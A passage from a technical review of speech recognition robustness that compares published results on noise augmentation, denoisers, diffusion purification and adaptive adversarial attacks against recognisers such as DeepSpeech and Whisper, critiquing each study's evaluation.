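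Liang, Huang and Lipton (2018), in *Learning Noise-Invariant Representations for Robust Speech Recognition*, compared a discriminator with a simpler use of paired data. Their own method computes the recogniser's internal representations of a clean recording and of its noisy copy, and penalises the difference between them. The figures below are character error rates on LibriSpeech:

| Test condition | Noisy training data only | With a discriminator | With a penalty on pairs |
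| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean speech | 6.4% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| Familiar kinds of noise, SNR 6 dB | 10.8% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| Other people talking, SNR 6 dB | 32.0% | 67.7% | 14.1% |
| Room echoes | 21.0% | 28.3% | 13.8% |

A discriminator compares noisy recordings as a group with clean recordings as a group, so it can miss cases where a noisy sentence has the representation of a different clean sentence. The penalty compares each noisy recording with its own clean original. The discriminator in a DAAE has the same weakness, though the DAAE's reconstruction loss uses pairs. Nafez and colleagues' defence for fine-tuned models includes a similar penalty, with attacked recordings in place of noisy ones.

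Liang and colleagues may not have found the best way to train their discriminator. When the recordings were made 6 dB louder, the error rate of the model trained with it rose from 6.5% to 9.8%, while that of the model trained on noisy data stayed at 6.4%. This suggests that the first model had a problem beyond its handling of noise. However, they did tune the settings separately for each method.

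### Adversarial autoencoders and emotion

A speech emotion recognition system classifies each utterance with one label, such as "angry", and does not transcribe the words. In *Adversarial Auto-encoders for Speech Based Emotion Recognition* (2018), Sahu, Gupta and colleagues used an AAE to compress 1,582 acoustic measurements of each utterance into a code of two numbers. Their data were 4,490 utterances by ten actors, labelled neutral, angry, sad or happy. The prior had four clusters, one per emotion, and the discriminator received the labels during training.

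A support vector machine correctly identified the emotion in 56.4% of utterances from the AAE's two-number codes, averaged over the four emotions. It scored 57.9% with all 1,582 measurements and 53.9% with 100-number codes from a plain autoencoder. Only the AAE was trained with the emotion labels, so its discriminator may not be the reason it scored higher than the plain autoencoder.

Latif, Rana and colleagues (2019) made a fairer comparison in *Multi-Task Semi-Supervised Adversarial Autoencoding for Speech Emotion Recognition*. They trained an autoencoder together with classifiers for emotion, speaker and gender, once with a discriminator on the codes and once without. The discriminator raised accuracy from 66.4% to 68.8% on one collection of acted speech and from 60.2% to 63.6% on another. These gains are modest given standard deviations of 1.2 to 2.3 points, but they are the clearest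 sign that shaping the codes can help with speech.

That benefit may not carry over to denoising for speech recognition. Neither study added noise to the recordings, and both judged the codes by how well they separate emotions. A code can preserve the emotion of an utterance while discarding most of its words, but speech recognition requires a reconstruction with every word intact.

### Does resistance to noise bring resistance to attacks?

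In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) tested this on four recognisers. They trained each one three times on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, once with no augmentation, once with recordings sped up or slowed down by 5%, and once with speed changes, background noise and reverberation. Then they ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted white-box attack on 300 recordings per model. The table compares models trained with no augmentation to those trained with all three kinds. "Seq2seq" stands for two encoder-decoder recognisers with different vocabularies and language models. Loudness is on Carlini and Wagner's scale.

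| Recogniser | WER in noise | Attacks that succeeded | Loudness of the perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | −35.4 → −35.4 dB |
| Seq2seq 1 | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88% → 74% | −27.2 → −23.9 dB |
| Seq2seq 2 | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98% → 96% | −42.0 → −37.7 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | −56.3 → −54.9 dB |

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation helps with both noise and attacks, and recommend using it routinely. The revised version of the paper, *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, adds black-box attacks and reaches the same conclusion. The two seq2seq models do show this effect. They improved the most in noise, and attacks on them succeeded less often and needed louder perturbations. But the protection is slight, since even in the best case the attacker obtained the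 exact sentence in about three out of four attempts.

A recogniser's accuracy in noise also does not predict its robustness to attack. Wav2vec 2.0 was by far the most accurate of the four recognisers in noise, but every attack succeeded against it. Changing only the speed of its training recordings, without adding noise, forced the attacker to make the perturbation about 6 dB louder, while the full augmentation made no difference. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that the gains may come from larger and more varied training data in general. Their white-box results rest on a single attack method, and Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, found that the relative strength of attacks varies considerably between recogniser designs.

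Whisper is a stronger test because it was trained on far more data. In their study of Whisper, Olivier and Raj compared it with a SpeechBrain transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. The two models had similar WERs on clean speech, 2.0% for Whisper small and 2.4% for the transformer. With white noise as strong as the speech, Whisper's WER was 52% and the transformer's was 89%. Under an untargeted PGD attack at an SNR of 40 dB, the WERs were 61.5% and 63.2%, so Whisper had almost none of the advantage it had in noise. The attack also raised Whisper's WER more than the white noise did, although the attack had a hundredth of the noise's amplitude.

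Whisper did resist targeted attacks somewhat better than the transformer. The attack made the transformer output the attacker's chosen sentence on every recording, compared with 53% of recordings for Whisper small and 82% for Whisper large. But Olivier and Raj tested only 17 recordings.

The two studies don't really conflict. Training on noise can make a model slightly harder to attack, but it does not prepare the model for the worst-case perturbation.

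### Attacks as training material

Training on attacks can in turn help with noise. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) used a form of adversarial training. They computed an FGSM perturbation of the acoustic features for each batch of training data, then trained the recogniser on the perturbed batch with the correct labels.

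The baseline had already been trained on noisy speech. Training on adversarial examples as well reduced its average word error rate (WER) from 11.05% to 9.49% on Aurora-4, a test with added noise and different microphones. The WER fell most when noise and an unfamiliar microphone occurred together (18.11% to 14.75%), but rose slightly on clean speech (3.21% to 3.51%). On real recordings from buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas, it fell from 30.55% to 28.82%.

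A control experiment indicates that the direction of the perturbation matters. Sun and colleagues trained a teacher recogniser on clean speech, then a student on the noisy copies to match both the correct labels and the teacher's outputs. This gave a WER of 9.70% on Aurora-4. Adding random perturbations of the same size reduced it only to 9.48%, while FGSM perturbations reduced it to 8.50%. FGSM uses the gradient to find changes to which the recogniser is currently sensitive, and random perturbations mostly miss them.

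Sun and colleagues did not attack the finished recogniser, so their results concern only noise and differences between microphones.

### What large-scale training has changed

In a small experiment by Donahue and colleagues, a denoiser helped the recogniser trained on clean speech but harmed the one trained on noisy speech. That pattern now dominates, and Whisper and its successors are like the recogniser trained on noisy speech, because they learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of varied recordings, many of them noisy.

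Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, placed MetricGAN+, a GAN-based denoiser optimised for measures of sound quality, in front of four recognisers. They used 500 mock medical consultations, both as recorded and with nine kinds and levels of added noise. Denoising increased the error rate in all 40 combinations, by between 1.1 and 46.6 points. These are the results for hospital background noise at an SNR of 10 dB, with a WER that ignores differences such as "5 mg" and "five milligrams":

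| Recogniser | Noisy recording | After denoising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| Parakeet (NVIDIA) | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 (Google) | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Parrotlet-a, trained for Indian healthcare | 4.2% | 9.2% |

A newer and more general model did no better. In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) isolated speech for five sizes of Whisper with the small version of SAM-Audio, which extracts a sound described in words from a mixture. SAM-Audio brought 72% of the English recordings closer to the clean original, yet the WER rose for every Whisper model in both English and Bengali. Several of these comparisons are not very informative because the WER was above 100% even before cleaning. This was true of Whisper large-v3 on English, probably because of a fault in the set-up, since the much smaller base model had a WER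 of 10.5%. In the four comparisons that started below 100%, cleaning raised the WER by 9 to 12 percentage points.

Both groups suspect that denoisers remove details that the recogniser uses and add artefacts that were absent from its training data, though neither experiment establishes the cause. The results do not rule out every denoiser. Neither group retrained the recogniser on denoised speech, although such retraining made a large difference for Donahue and colleagues, and Islam and colleagues cite a denoiser that reduced the WER on a noisy benchmark by more than 30% in relative terms. But a general-purpose denoiser is now more likely to harm the accuracy of a large, unmodified public recogniser than to improve it.

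This makes a denoiser harder to justify as a defence. In 2014, one could be worth using for its benefits on noisy recordings alone, and any protection from attacks would have been an extra benefit. In Chondhekar and colleagues' tests, denoising recordings with no added noise lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.2 points, so a similar denoiser would need to protect against attacks well enough to make up for that loss.

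## Speech denoisers tested on attacks that ignore them

No published experiment appears to have put a DAAE or an AAE in front of a speech recogniser under attack. The closest design is A-GAN, an autoencoder-based GAN, which appears only as a baseline in papers about other defences. Experiments with other designs therefore have to show whether a denoiser can protect a recogniser well enough to justify the accuracy lost on clean speech. Most of these experiments use a fixed attack, designed without taking the denoiser into account.

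### Encoder-decoder denoisers

A U-Net is similar to a denoising autoencoder. Its encoder shortens the recording layer by layer and its decoder lengthens it again, but skip connections carry each encoder layer's output directly to the matching decoder layer. Fine detail can therefore bypass the narrow middle of the network, which helps preserve the speech but may also help preserve a perturbation.

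Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Speech Adversarial Examples Using Self-Attention U-Net Enhancement*, added an attention mechanism so that the decoder could use earlier parts of the recording. They trained the network on LibriSpeech recordings mixed with 40 kinds of noise. It worked well on ordinary noise, raising the PESQ quality estimate from 1.97 to 2.88. On recordings attacked with Yakura and Sakuma's method, the SNR rose from −1.5 to 7.7 dB, so the error had about an eighth as much energy as before. But PESQ fell from 1.31 to 1.18, and two measures of intelligibility also fell.

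The effect on DeepSpeech was modest. The attacker's phrase was "open the door":

| Recogniser | Attacker's phrase, no denoiser | Attacker's phrase, U-Net | WER, no denoiser | WER, U-Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSpeech | 90% | 83% | 85.9% | 66.1% |
| DeepSpeech with adversarial training | 27% | 18% | 19.4% | 17.2% |

Adversarial training produced nearly all of the improvement, and the denoiser then took off another 2.2 points. The success rate and WER are also hard to reconcile. A success rate of 83% should come with a WER well above 66%, because almost every spoken word is wrong whenever DeepSpeech outputs "open the door".

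Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual-Based Deep-Learning Denoiser as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems*, tried a similar network on the Kenansville attack, which deletes faint frequencies. They started from DEMUCS, a public denoiser with skip connections that other researchers had trained on noisy speech, and trained it a little further with a loss modelled on hearing:

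$$0.45\,\|x-\hat x\|_1+0.45\,L_{\mathrm{STFT}}(x,\hat x)+0.45\,\|F(x)-F(\hat x)\|_1$$

Here x is the clean recording and x̂ the denoised one. The first term compares samples and the second compares the strength of each frequency over time. In the third, F stands for the internal activations of a separate network that had learned from listeners' judgements of whether two recordings sound the same. These are the WERs on about five hours of LibriSpeech, with DeepSpeech 2 as the recogniser:

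| Defence | 10 dB | 15 dB | 20 dB | 25 dB | 30 dB | No attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.4% | 56.5% | 27.7% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 9.9% |
| MP3 compression | 85.2% | 62.6% | 36.2% | 22.7% | 17.1% | 13.1% |
| DEMUCS as released | 70.4% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 13.8% | 11.2% | 10.0% |
| DEMUCS with the hearing-based loss | 71.3% | 42.0% | 19.9% | 12.6% | 10.8% | 10.0% |

At 20 dB the best denoiser undid about 44% of the damage and barely worsened recognition of clean speech. That is better than one might expect against an attack that adds no sound to remove, and it suggests that the network restored some of what was missing. However, DeepSpeech 2 is a much weaker recogniser than Whisper, and Chondhekar and colleagues found that a denoiser made Whisper's transcripts worse even for recordings with no added noise.

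Sreeram and colleagues justify the third term by arguing that a denoiser should bring the recording closer to what a person hears, since they are concerned with attacks that people don't notice. This argument is a little odd for Kenansville, because if listeners barely miss the deleted frequencies, a loss based on their judgements does little to train the network to restore them. The extra training also used different data from the original training, namely speech with white or pink noise at 18 to 30 dB. The improvement appears at 15 to 30 dB and vanishes at 10 dB, so training on mild noise could explain it equally well. Sreeram and colleagues don't report training on the same data without the third term, which would have shown whether the term caused the improvement. They suggest training the denoiser on attacked recordings instead, as Joshi and colleagues later did.

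### Searching for clean speech that matches

Between 2020 and 2022 Mohammad Esmaeilpour and co-workers in Montréal published four defences built on GANs. The generator G of such a network turns a short list of random numbers z into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Discriminator training on real recordings teaches it to make realistic ones. To clean a recording, the defence keeps G fixed and adjusts z until the output resembles the recording's spectrogram s:

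$$z^*=\arg\min_{z}\,d\big(G(z),\,s\big)$$

The recogniser then transcribes sound rebuilt from G(z*) instead of the original. If the generator can produce only clean speech, the closest match should lack the perturbation. An autoencoder computes its code in a single pass, so a perturbation can lead it to an unsuitable code. The search instead keeps correcting z until the output matches.

*Class-Conditional Defense GAN Against End-to-End Speech Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2020) uses a z of 128 numbers, and its search took 54 to 67 steps on average. The distance d compares the spectrograms' eigenvalues, which summarise each spectrogram when it is treated as a matrix, because the group had earlier found that attacked recordings have unusual eigenvalues. To turn the spectrogram back into sound, the defence reuses the attacked recording's phase (the timing of each frequency's wave).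 This avoids the hiss that a new phase would have added, but it lets through the part of the perturbation that is in the phase.

Long recordings are a problem for the defence. It resizes spectrograms to 128 by 128 points, so each column of a six-second recording would cover 47 milliseconds, about as long as a short speech sound. *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2021) says that the defence might fail on recordings longer than six seconds. The GAN was also unstable in training and collapsed after roughly 10,000 iterations. To stabilise it, that paper adds more discriminators, and *Cyclic Defense GAN Against Speech Adversarial Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2021) uses a second generator. The last version, *RSD-GAN* (Esmaeilpour, Chaalia and Cardinal, 2022), constrains the discriminator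 but still does considerably worse on long recordings with several speakers.

Three of these papers give WERs for DeepSpeech that can be set side by side. The first two columns are for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the third is an average over many attacks:

| Defence | Class-conditional paper, 2020 | Cyclic paper, 2021 | RSD-GAN paper, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compression | 17.4% | – | 29.0% |
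| A-GAN | 24.0% | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Class-conditional GAN | 5.4% | 16.8% | 9.3% |
| Cyclic GAN | – | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| RSD-GAN | – | – | 6.1% |

A-GAN is the defence in the table most relevant to the DAAE. Other researchers had proposed it to protect emotion recognition, and it rebuilds a recording's features with an autoencoder. Esmaeilpour and colleagues mention no discriminator acting on its codes, so it isn't an AAE in the sense used here. It did worse than file compression in the 2020 paper and better in the 2022 paper, which also reports that it becomes extremely unstable on speech longer than 5.6 seconds. These results are weak evidence against the DAAE, because Esmaeilpour and colleagues were comparing A-GAN with their own methods and the results vary so much between papers. For instance, the class-conditional GAN's WER tripled between the paper that introduced it and the next one.

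The absolute figures are hard to believe. Lingvo transcribed 67% of attacked LibriSpeech recordings without error after the class-conditional GAN had cleaned them, and 71% after the cyclic GAN had. Qin and colleagues found that Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of unattacked LibriSpeech recordings without error. A cleaned recording should not be easier to transcribe than an untouched one. The Montréal group may have used easier recordings or counted differently (the 2022 paper defines the denominator of the WER as the number of the attacker's phrases). A WER on clean speech would have helped to explain the gap, but none of the three papers reports one.

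### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise in many small steps. People mostly use such models to generate images or sound from pure noise. For purification, one stops much earlier, adding just enough noise to drown the perturbation and then removing both together. AudioPure had applied this to single-word commands. With n steps of noise, the attacked recording becomes

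$$x_n=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\;\epsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\beta_i)$$

where ε is Gaussian noise and β_i sets how much of it step i adds. In the reverse direction the network looks at x_n, estimates the noise in it, subtracts a share and repeats until it is back at step zero. Each step does much the same job as a denoising autoencoder, and Alain and Bengio's result applies in the same way: removing noise moves the recording towards more likely speech.

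In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) tested the method on whole sentences. They purified the audio with DiffWave, a public model with 6.9 million parameters, using between one and five of its 200 steps. In its noise schedule, β starts at 0.0001 and increases by a fixed amount at each step. After two steps ᾱ is 0.9997, so the added noise has a root-mean-square (RMS) value of 0.017 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is 17 times the RMS value of a perturbation that shifts every sample by 0.001, and it gives an SNR of 15 dB for a recording with an RMS value of 0.1.

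They took 900 Common Voice recordings, 300 each of short, medium and long sentences, and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. Errors are per character (CER), and these are the results for the long sentences:

| Steps | Exact target sentence | CER, attacked speech | CER, clean speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 94.3% | 75.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 64.4% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 0% | 60.0% | 35.2% |
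| 4 | 0% | 55.1% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 0% | 55.6% | 52.5% |

Two steps stopped every attack at all three lengths, which Kühne and colleagues call a complete defence. It is complete in the sense that DeepSpeech never produced the attacker's sentence, but six in ten characters were still wrong. Weak random noise is enough to break Carlini and Wagner's quietest perturbations, so a burst of static would achieve most of what the second column shows. As the number of steps increases, the two CER columns converge mainly because the error rate on clean speech rises.

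The cost depends on length. On short sentences, two steps lowered the CER under attack by 26 points and raised it on clean speech by 13. On long ones, they lowered it by 15 and raised it by 21, so cleaning every long recording would do harm overall even if half of them were attacks. Kühne and colleagues used DiffWave as released, and a model trained on similar sentences might do less damage. (Their figures also deepen the doubt about the defence GANs. DeepSpeech's CER on untouched Common Voice recordings was 14% to 22%, and the GAN papers report WERs of 5% to 8% for recordings from the same collection after an attack.)

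Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WavePurifier*, report far better transcripts. They treat the spectrogram as an image and clean it with a diffusion model fine-tuned on speech. Their theory describes a trade-off in the number of diffusion steps. If the clean and attacked recordings receive the same noise, the distance between them shrinks to √ᾱ times the size of δ, which favours many steps. But their bound on the distance between the cleaned recording and the original grows with the number of steps. That bound is lowest with no steps, where it equals the size of δ, so it doesn't show that cleaning helps. Shrinkage can't explain Kühne and colleagues' result, because two of their steps shrink the perturbation by only 0.015%, so the result must come from adding noise and removing it.

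The case for WavePurifier rests on its experiments. Its main idea is to clean different frequencies by different amounts. Guo and colleagues tried hundreds of combinations and settled on 56 steps below 2 kHz and 40 above. The defence cleans a spectrogram for each band separately, joins the bands, adds the original phase and runs an ordinary noise-reduction program on the result.

They attacked 100 recordings of about five seconds from TIMIT, a collection of read sentences, in three ways, making 300 attacked recordings:

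| Attack | Recogniser | Attack success with no defence | CER after WavePurifier | CER below 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Wagner | DeepSpeech | 100% | about 10% | 98% |
| Qin and colleagues | Lingvo | 96% | about 5% | 100% |
| SpecPatch, made to work on varied sentences | DeepSpeech | 87% | about 20% | 100% |

Here the defence blocks the attacker's words and also recovers most of the speaker's. Diffusion accounts for only part of this result. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the best combination of steps gave a CER of 21%, and the noise-reduction program lowered it to about 10%. Guo and colleagues chose the number of steps using the same attacked recordings they tested on, but this probably improved the results only slightly, because they had only three numbers to set.

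Two gaps in the WavePurifier evaluation matter more. Guo and colleagues say that WavePurifier preserves clean commands, but they give no error rate for clean speech, where Kühne and colleagues found the damage. Guo and colleagues also count at least nine of ten attacked recordings as successfully cleaned in a test with background noise at about three times the amplitude of the speech. Whisper small, a far better recogniser than DeepSpeech, got half the words wrong in white noise only as strong as the speech. The kinds of noise differ, but a result this good needs repeating on more than ten recordings.

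WavePurifier also took 8.9 seconds to clean a five-second recording on a desktop computer, which is too slow for a voice assistant, though a server with eight graphics cards took only 0.6 seconds.

### Detecting an attack by cleaning it

A denoiser that ruins the transcript can still be useful as an alarm. Suppose someone says "please turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser outputs "open all doors". After cleaning, the output might be "please turn of the chicken lie". That is a poor transcript, but it has almost nothing in common with the first one. For an ordinary recording the two should be much more alike. Kühne and colleagues raise the alarm when

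$$\mathrm{CER}\big(f(g(x)),\,f(x)\big)>0.57$$

with two diffusion steps as the cleaner g. The method needs neither the correct transcript nor a classifier trained on attacks, although they did use a tenth of their recordings, half of them attacked, to choose the threshold and the number of steps.

The system caught 94% to 98% of the attacks but also flagged 19% to 24% of the clean recordings. Its overall accuracy of 87% to 88% comes from a test in which half the recordings were attacks. If one recording in a thousand were an attack, the system would raise about 220 false alarms for every attack it caught, and people would soon stop using a voice assistant that refused a fifth of their requests. A gentler denoiser would help, because most of the false alarms presumably come from the denoiser damaging clean speech.

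The detector could also control how much each recording is cleaned. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that diffusion defences typically treat every input alike, so ordinary recordings are subject to all the drawbacks of cleaning. In Kühne and colleagues' test, cleaning only suspicious recordings would leave about four-fifths of the unattacked ones untouched.

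Tarutani, Ueda and Kato (2020), in *Propose a Defense Method against Audio Adversarial Attack*, used plain autoencoders to detect attacks without comparing transcripts. They trained one autoencoder for each command, on normal recordings of that command. If the recogniser outputs "yes", the "yes" autoencoder reconstructs the recording's features, and a large error means that the sound was probably something else. This caught most attacks hidden in sentences but only about 30% of those hidden in single words. A whole sentence is much longer than "yes", so the autoencoder may have been detecting little more than the difference in length. The method also needs a separate autoencoder for every possible transcript, which limits it to devices with a short list of commands.

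### What a fixed attack can establish

The main results, side by side:

| Denoiser | Recogniser | Attack | Recordings attacked | Under attack, before → after | Clean speech, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-attention U-Net | DeepSpeech | Yakura and Sakuma | not stated | WER 85.9% → 66.1% | not reported |
| DEMUCS, hearing-based loss | DeepSpeech 2 | Kenansville, 20 dB | about 5 hours | WER 27.7% → 19.9% | WER 9.9% → 10.0% |
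| Class-conditional GAN | DeepSpeech | Carlini and Wagner | 1,000 | WER not given → 5.4% | not reported |
| Cyclic GAN | DeepSpeech | Carlini and Wagner | about 4,500 | WER not given → 8.2% | not reported |
| DiffWave, two steps | DeepSpeech | Carlini and Wagner | 300 long sentences | CER 75.3% → 60.0% | CER 13.9% → 35.2% |
| WavePurifier | DeepSpeech | Carlini and Wagner | 100 | CER not given → about 10% | not reported |

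Only two rows show how much the denoiser degrades recognition when there is no attack. Its omission from the other rows is strange, because this is the only figure that does not depend on the choice of attack.

A fixed attack can prove that a denoiser fails. An attacker who knows about the denoiser may still use the perturbation computed without it, so knowledge can only help:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),y\big)\ \ge\ L\big(f(g(x+\delta_{\mathrm{fixed}})),y\big)$$

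The U-Net on its own needs no further testing, because it left two-thirds of the words wrong even against an attack that was not designed to bypass it.

A denoiser's success against attacks that ignore it proves much less. It shows that the denoiser can stop an attacker who prepares a recording on a public recogniser without knowing that the real one has a denoiser in front of it. Such attackers are plausible, and stopping them has some value. But most of the successes in the table are against Carlini and Wagner's attack in its quietest, most fragile form. Including random noise in the optimisation made that attack survive the noise, and a fixed test can't rule out that including a denoiser would make it survive the denoiser too.

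Guo and colleagues considered this attack but did not run it. Computing gradients through their three diffusion passes exhausted the 11 gigabytes of memory on their graphics card, and they argue that an attack needing so much computation is impractical. However, their card dates from 2017, and an attacker can rent one with more memory.

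## Speech denoisers tested on attacks that take them into account

Adaptive attacks on diffusion denoisers are slow but feasible. Two groups have found ways around the memory problem that kept Guo and colleagues from attacking their own denoiser. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, computed gradients through 25 steps of a diffusion denoiser. They discarded most intermediate results and recomputed them when needed, which roughly doubled the computation but made memory use almost independent of the number of steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, solved a second equation alongside the denoiser's own to get the full gradient without storing every step.

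### How the attacker gets a gradient

An attacker who has both the denoiser g and the recogniser f can treat them as one network. If u = g(x + δ) is the cleaned recording, the chain rule of calculus gives

$$\nabla_{\delta}L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),t\big)=J_g(x+\delta)^{\top}\;\nabla_u L\big(f(u),t\big)$$

The first factor is the denoiser's Jacobian, a matrix showing how much each output sample changes when one input sample changes. In the earlier Gaussian example, it contains just the fractions of a shift that survive cleaning, 0.80 and 0.038. The second factor is the recogniser's gradient at the cleaned recording. The combined gradient is therefore weighted towards the directions in which a perturbation survives cleaning.

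According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), this calculation is often enough to defeat a smooth, differentiable denoiser. Other defences yield no useful gradient. Some contain a step such as rounding, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Some act at random, so a gradient from one run is wrong for the next. Others apply a network so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues call these obfuscated gradients. Harmful perturbations can still exist, but gradient descent has trouble finding them.

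Their remedy for a missing derivative is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real denoiser forwards but replaces it with a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient. Since a denoiser's output resembles its input, the simplest replacement is the identity, which changes nothing:

$$\nabla_{\delta}L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),t\big)\approx\nabla_u L\big(f(u),t\big)\Big|_{u=g(x+\delta)}$$

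The attacker computes the recogniser's gradient at the cleaned recording and applies it to the uncleaned one, which amounts to replacing the denoiser's Jacobian with the identity matrix. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The replacement also discards the information in the Jacobian about which changes to the recording survive denoising.

Athalye and colleagues attack randomised defences with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random runs at every step. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT for images that had to keep fooling a classifier from different angles, and Yakura and Sakuma apply the same idea when they average over rooms. Other defences, such as the Montréal group's GANs, run a search. The attacker can sometimes avoid it by working directly with inputs that the search would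 leave unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine image defences from a 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Later papers began to include adaptive tests, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defences whose inventors had attempted such tests, as reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They concluded that an adaptive attack needs careful tuning to each defence and cannot be automated.

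An adaptive test shows signs of having gone wrong if a single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one, if an attacker without gradients beats one who has them, or if a much larger perturbation limit does not make the attack much more successful. These checks are also useful for the speech experiments, most of which were run by the people who proposed the defence.

### Training the denoiser against the whole chain

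Joshi and colleagues ran the most informative adaptive test on a full recogniser, the Conformer hybrid. Their denoiser is a TasNet, a convolutional network that encodes the waveform, strengthens or weakens parts of the code with a mask, and decodes the result. They trained it to recover the original LibriSpeech recordings from attacked versions, so it works like a denoising autoencoder with PGD perturbations as the corruption. They computed these perturbations in advance on a system without the denoiser.

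They then fine-tuned the denoiser on adaptive attacks. With φ for the denoiser's parameters and θ for the recogniser's, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big]$$

This is Mądry and colleagues' objective for adversarial training, with the denoiser included in the system under attack. Joshi and colleagues approximated the inner maximisation with a few steps of PGD against the current networks. In a second version, they froze the recogniser and trained only φ.

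The test used 100 LibriSpeech recordings and a target sentence of similar length for each. These are the ground-truth ("truth") and target WERs after 500 steps of PGD:

| System | Clean speech | Truth, ε = 0.01 | Target, ε = 0.01 | Truth, ε = 0.1 | Target, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 4.53% | 97.81% | 40.71% | 100.59% | 16.47% |
| Random noise only | 4.78% | 101.41% | 16.37% | 101.22% | 17.19% |
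| Denoiser | 4.63% | 94.05% | 55.40% | 92.44% | 71.96% |
| Adversarial training of the recogniser | 4.97% | 68.84% | 91.07% | 101.95% | 10.03% |
| Adversarial training of both networks | 5.17% | 62.36% | 97.94% | 96.25% | 48.92% |
| Adversarial training of the denoiser, recogniser frozen | 5.70% | 25.40% | 100.05% | 82.84% | 93.23% |

All the defended systems also add weak random noise (standard deviation 0.001) to the input. The noise alone did not protect the recogniser, and at the smaller limit it brought the output closer to the attacker's sentence.

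The ordinary denoiser left 94% of the words wrong, even though it was trained on attacks. A weaker test would have made it look much better. After only seven steps at the same limit, the WER was 41% with the denoiser and 64% with no defence. At a limit of 0.001, the WER after seven steps was 5.9% with the denoiser and 25.9% without it.

Fine-tuning the same denoiser on adaptive attacks reduced the WER from 94% to 25% with no change in architecture, so the improvement came from the training. This matters for the DAAE because its training does not include a search for the worst perturbation. Before fine-tuning, Joshi and colleagues' denoiser failed against adaptive attacks even though it was trained on a more relevant kind of corruption than a DAAE is.

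The improvement came with a 1.17-point increase in WER on clean speech. Joshi and colleagues had frozen the recogniser partly to protect its accuracy on clean speech, yet this version had the highest clean WER. The result fits better with their other reason for freezing it, which was that the denoiser is much smaller than the recogniser and should need less training.

At a limit of 0.1 the best system still kept the attacker from getting the chosen sentence, but 83% of the spoken words were wrong. Such a perturbation is very audible, and Joshi and colleagues point out that ordinary noise of that strength would also damage the transcript. It is also five times the largest limit they used in the recogniser's adversarial training. Their abstract averages the results at the two limits into an improvement of 45 points, which conceals a gain of 72 points at 0.01 and one of only 18 at 0.1. (The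 abstract also says that the best defence increased the WER under the seven-step attack by 22.3 points. This is a misprint, since the paper's text and results show a decrease of that size.)

The result at 0.1 includes one of the warning signs. A single FGSM step raised the best system's WER to 90%, more than PGD did with seven steps (65%) or 500 (83%). This doesn't prove that the iterative attack failed, because FGSM moves every sample by the full limit and so may add more noise than PGD. All the attacks were also designed to produce a target sentence, and damaged the original transcript only as a side effect. Joshi and colleagues did not test an untargeted attack, which would maximise the errors directly, so 25% is probably not the highest WER possible at a limit of 0.01.

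### Diffusion and spoken digits

Wu and colleagues' defence, AudioPure, purifies recordings with DiffWave. They tested it on recordings of the ten spoken digits. The network behind the denoiser is a classifier that only has to choose one of ten words, and the results are accuracies instead of WERs. The attacks are PGD with a limit of 0.002 and gradients through the whole system:

| Defence | No attack | 10 steps | 70 steps |
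| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 3% | 1% |
| TasNet denoiser trained on stored attacks | 98% | 13% | 1% |
| The same denoiser, fine-tuned on adaptive attacks | 90% | 52% | 41% |
| Adversarial training of the classifier | 100% | 86% | 72% |
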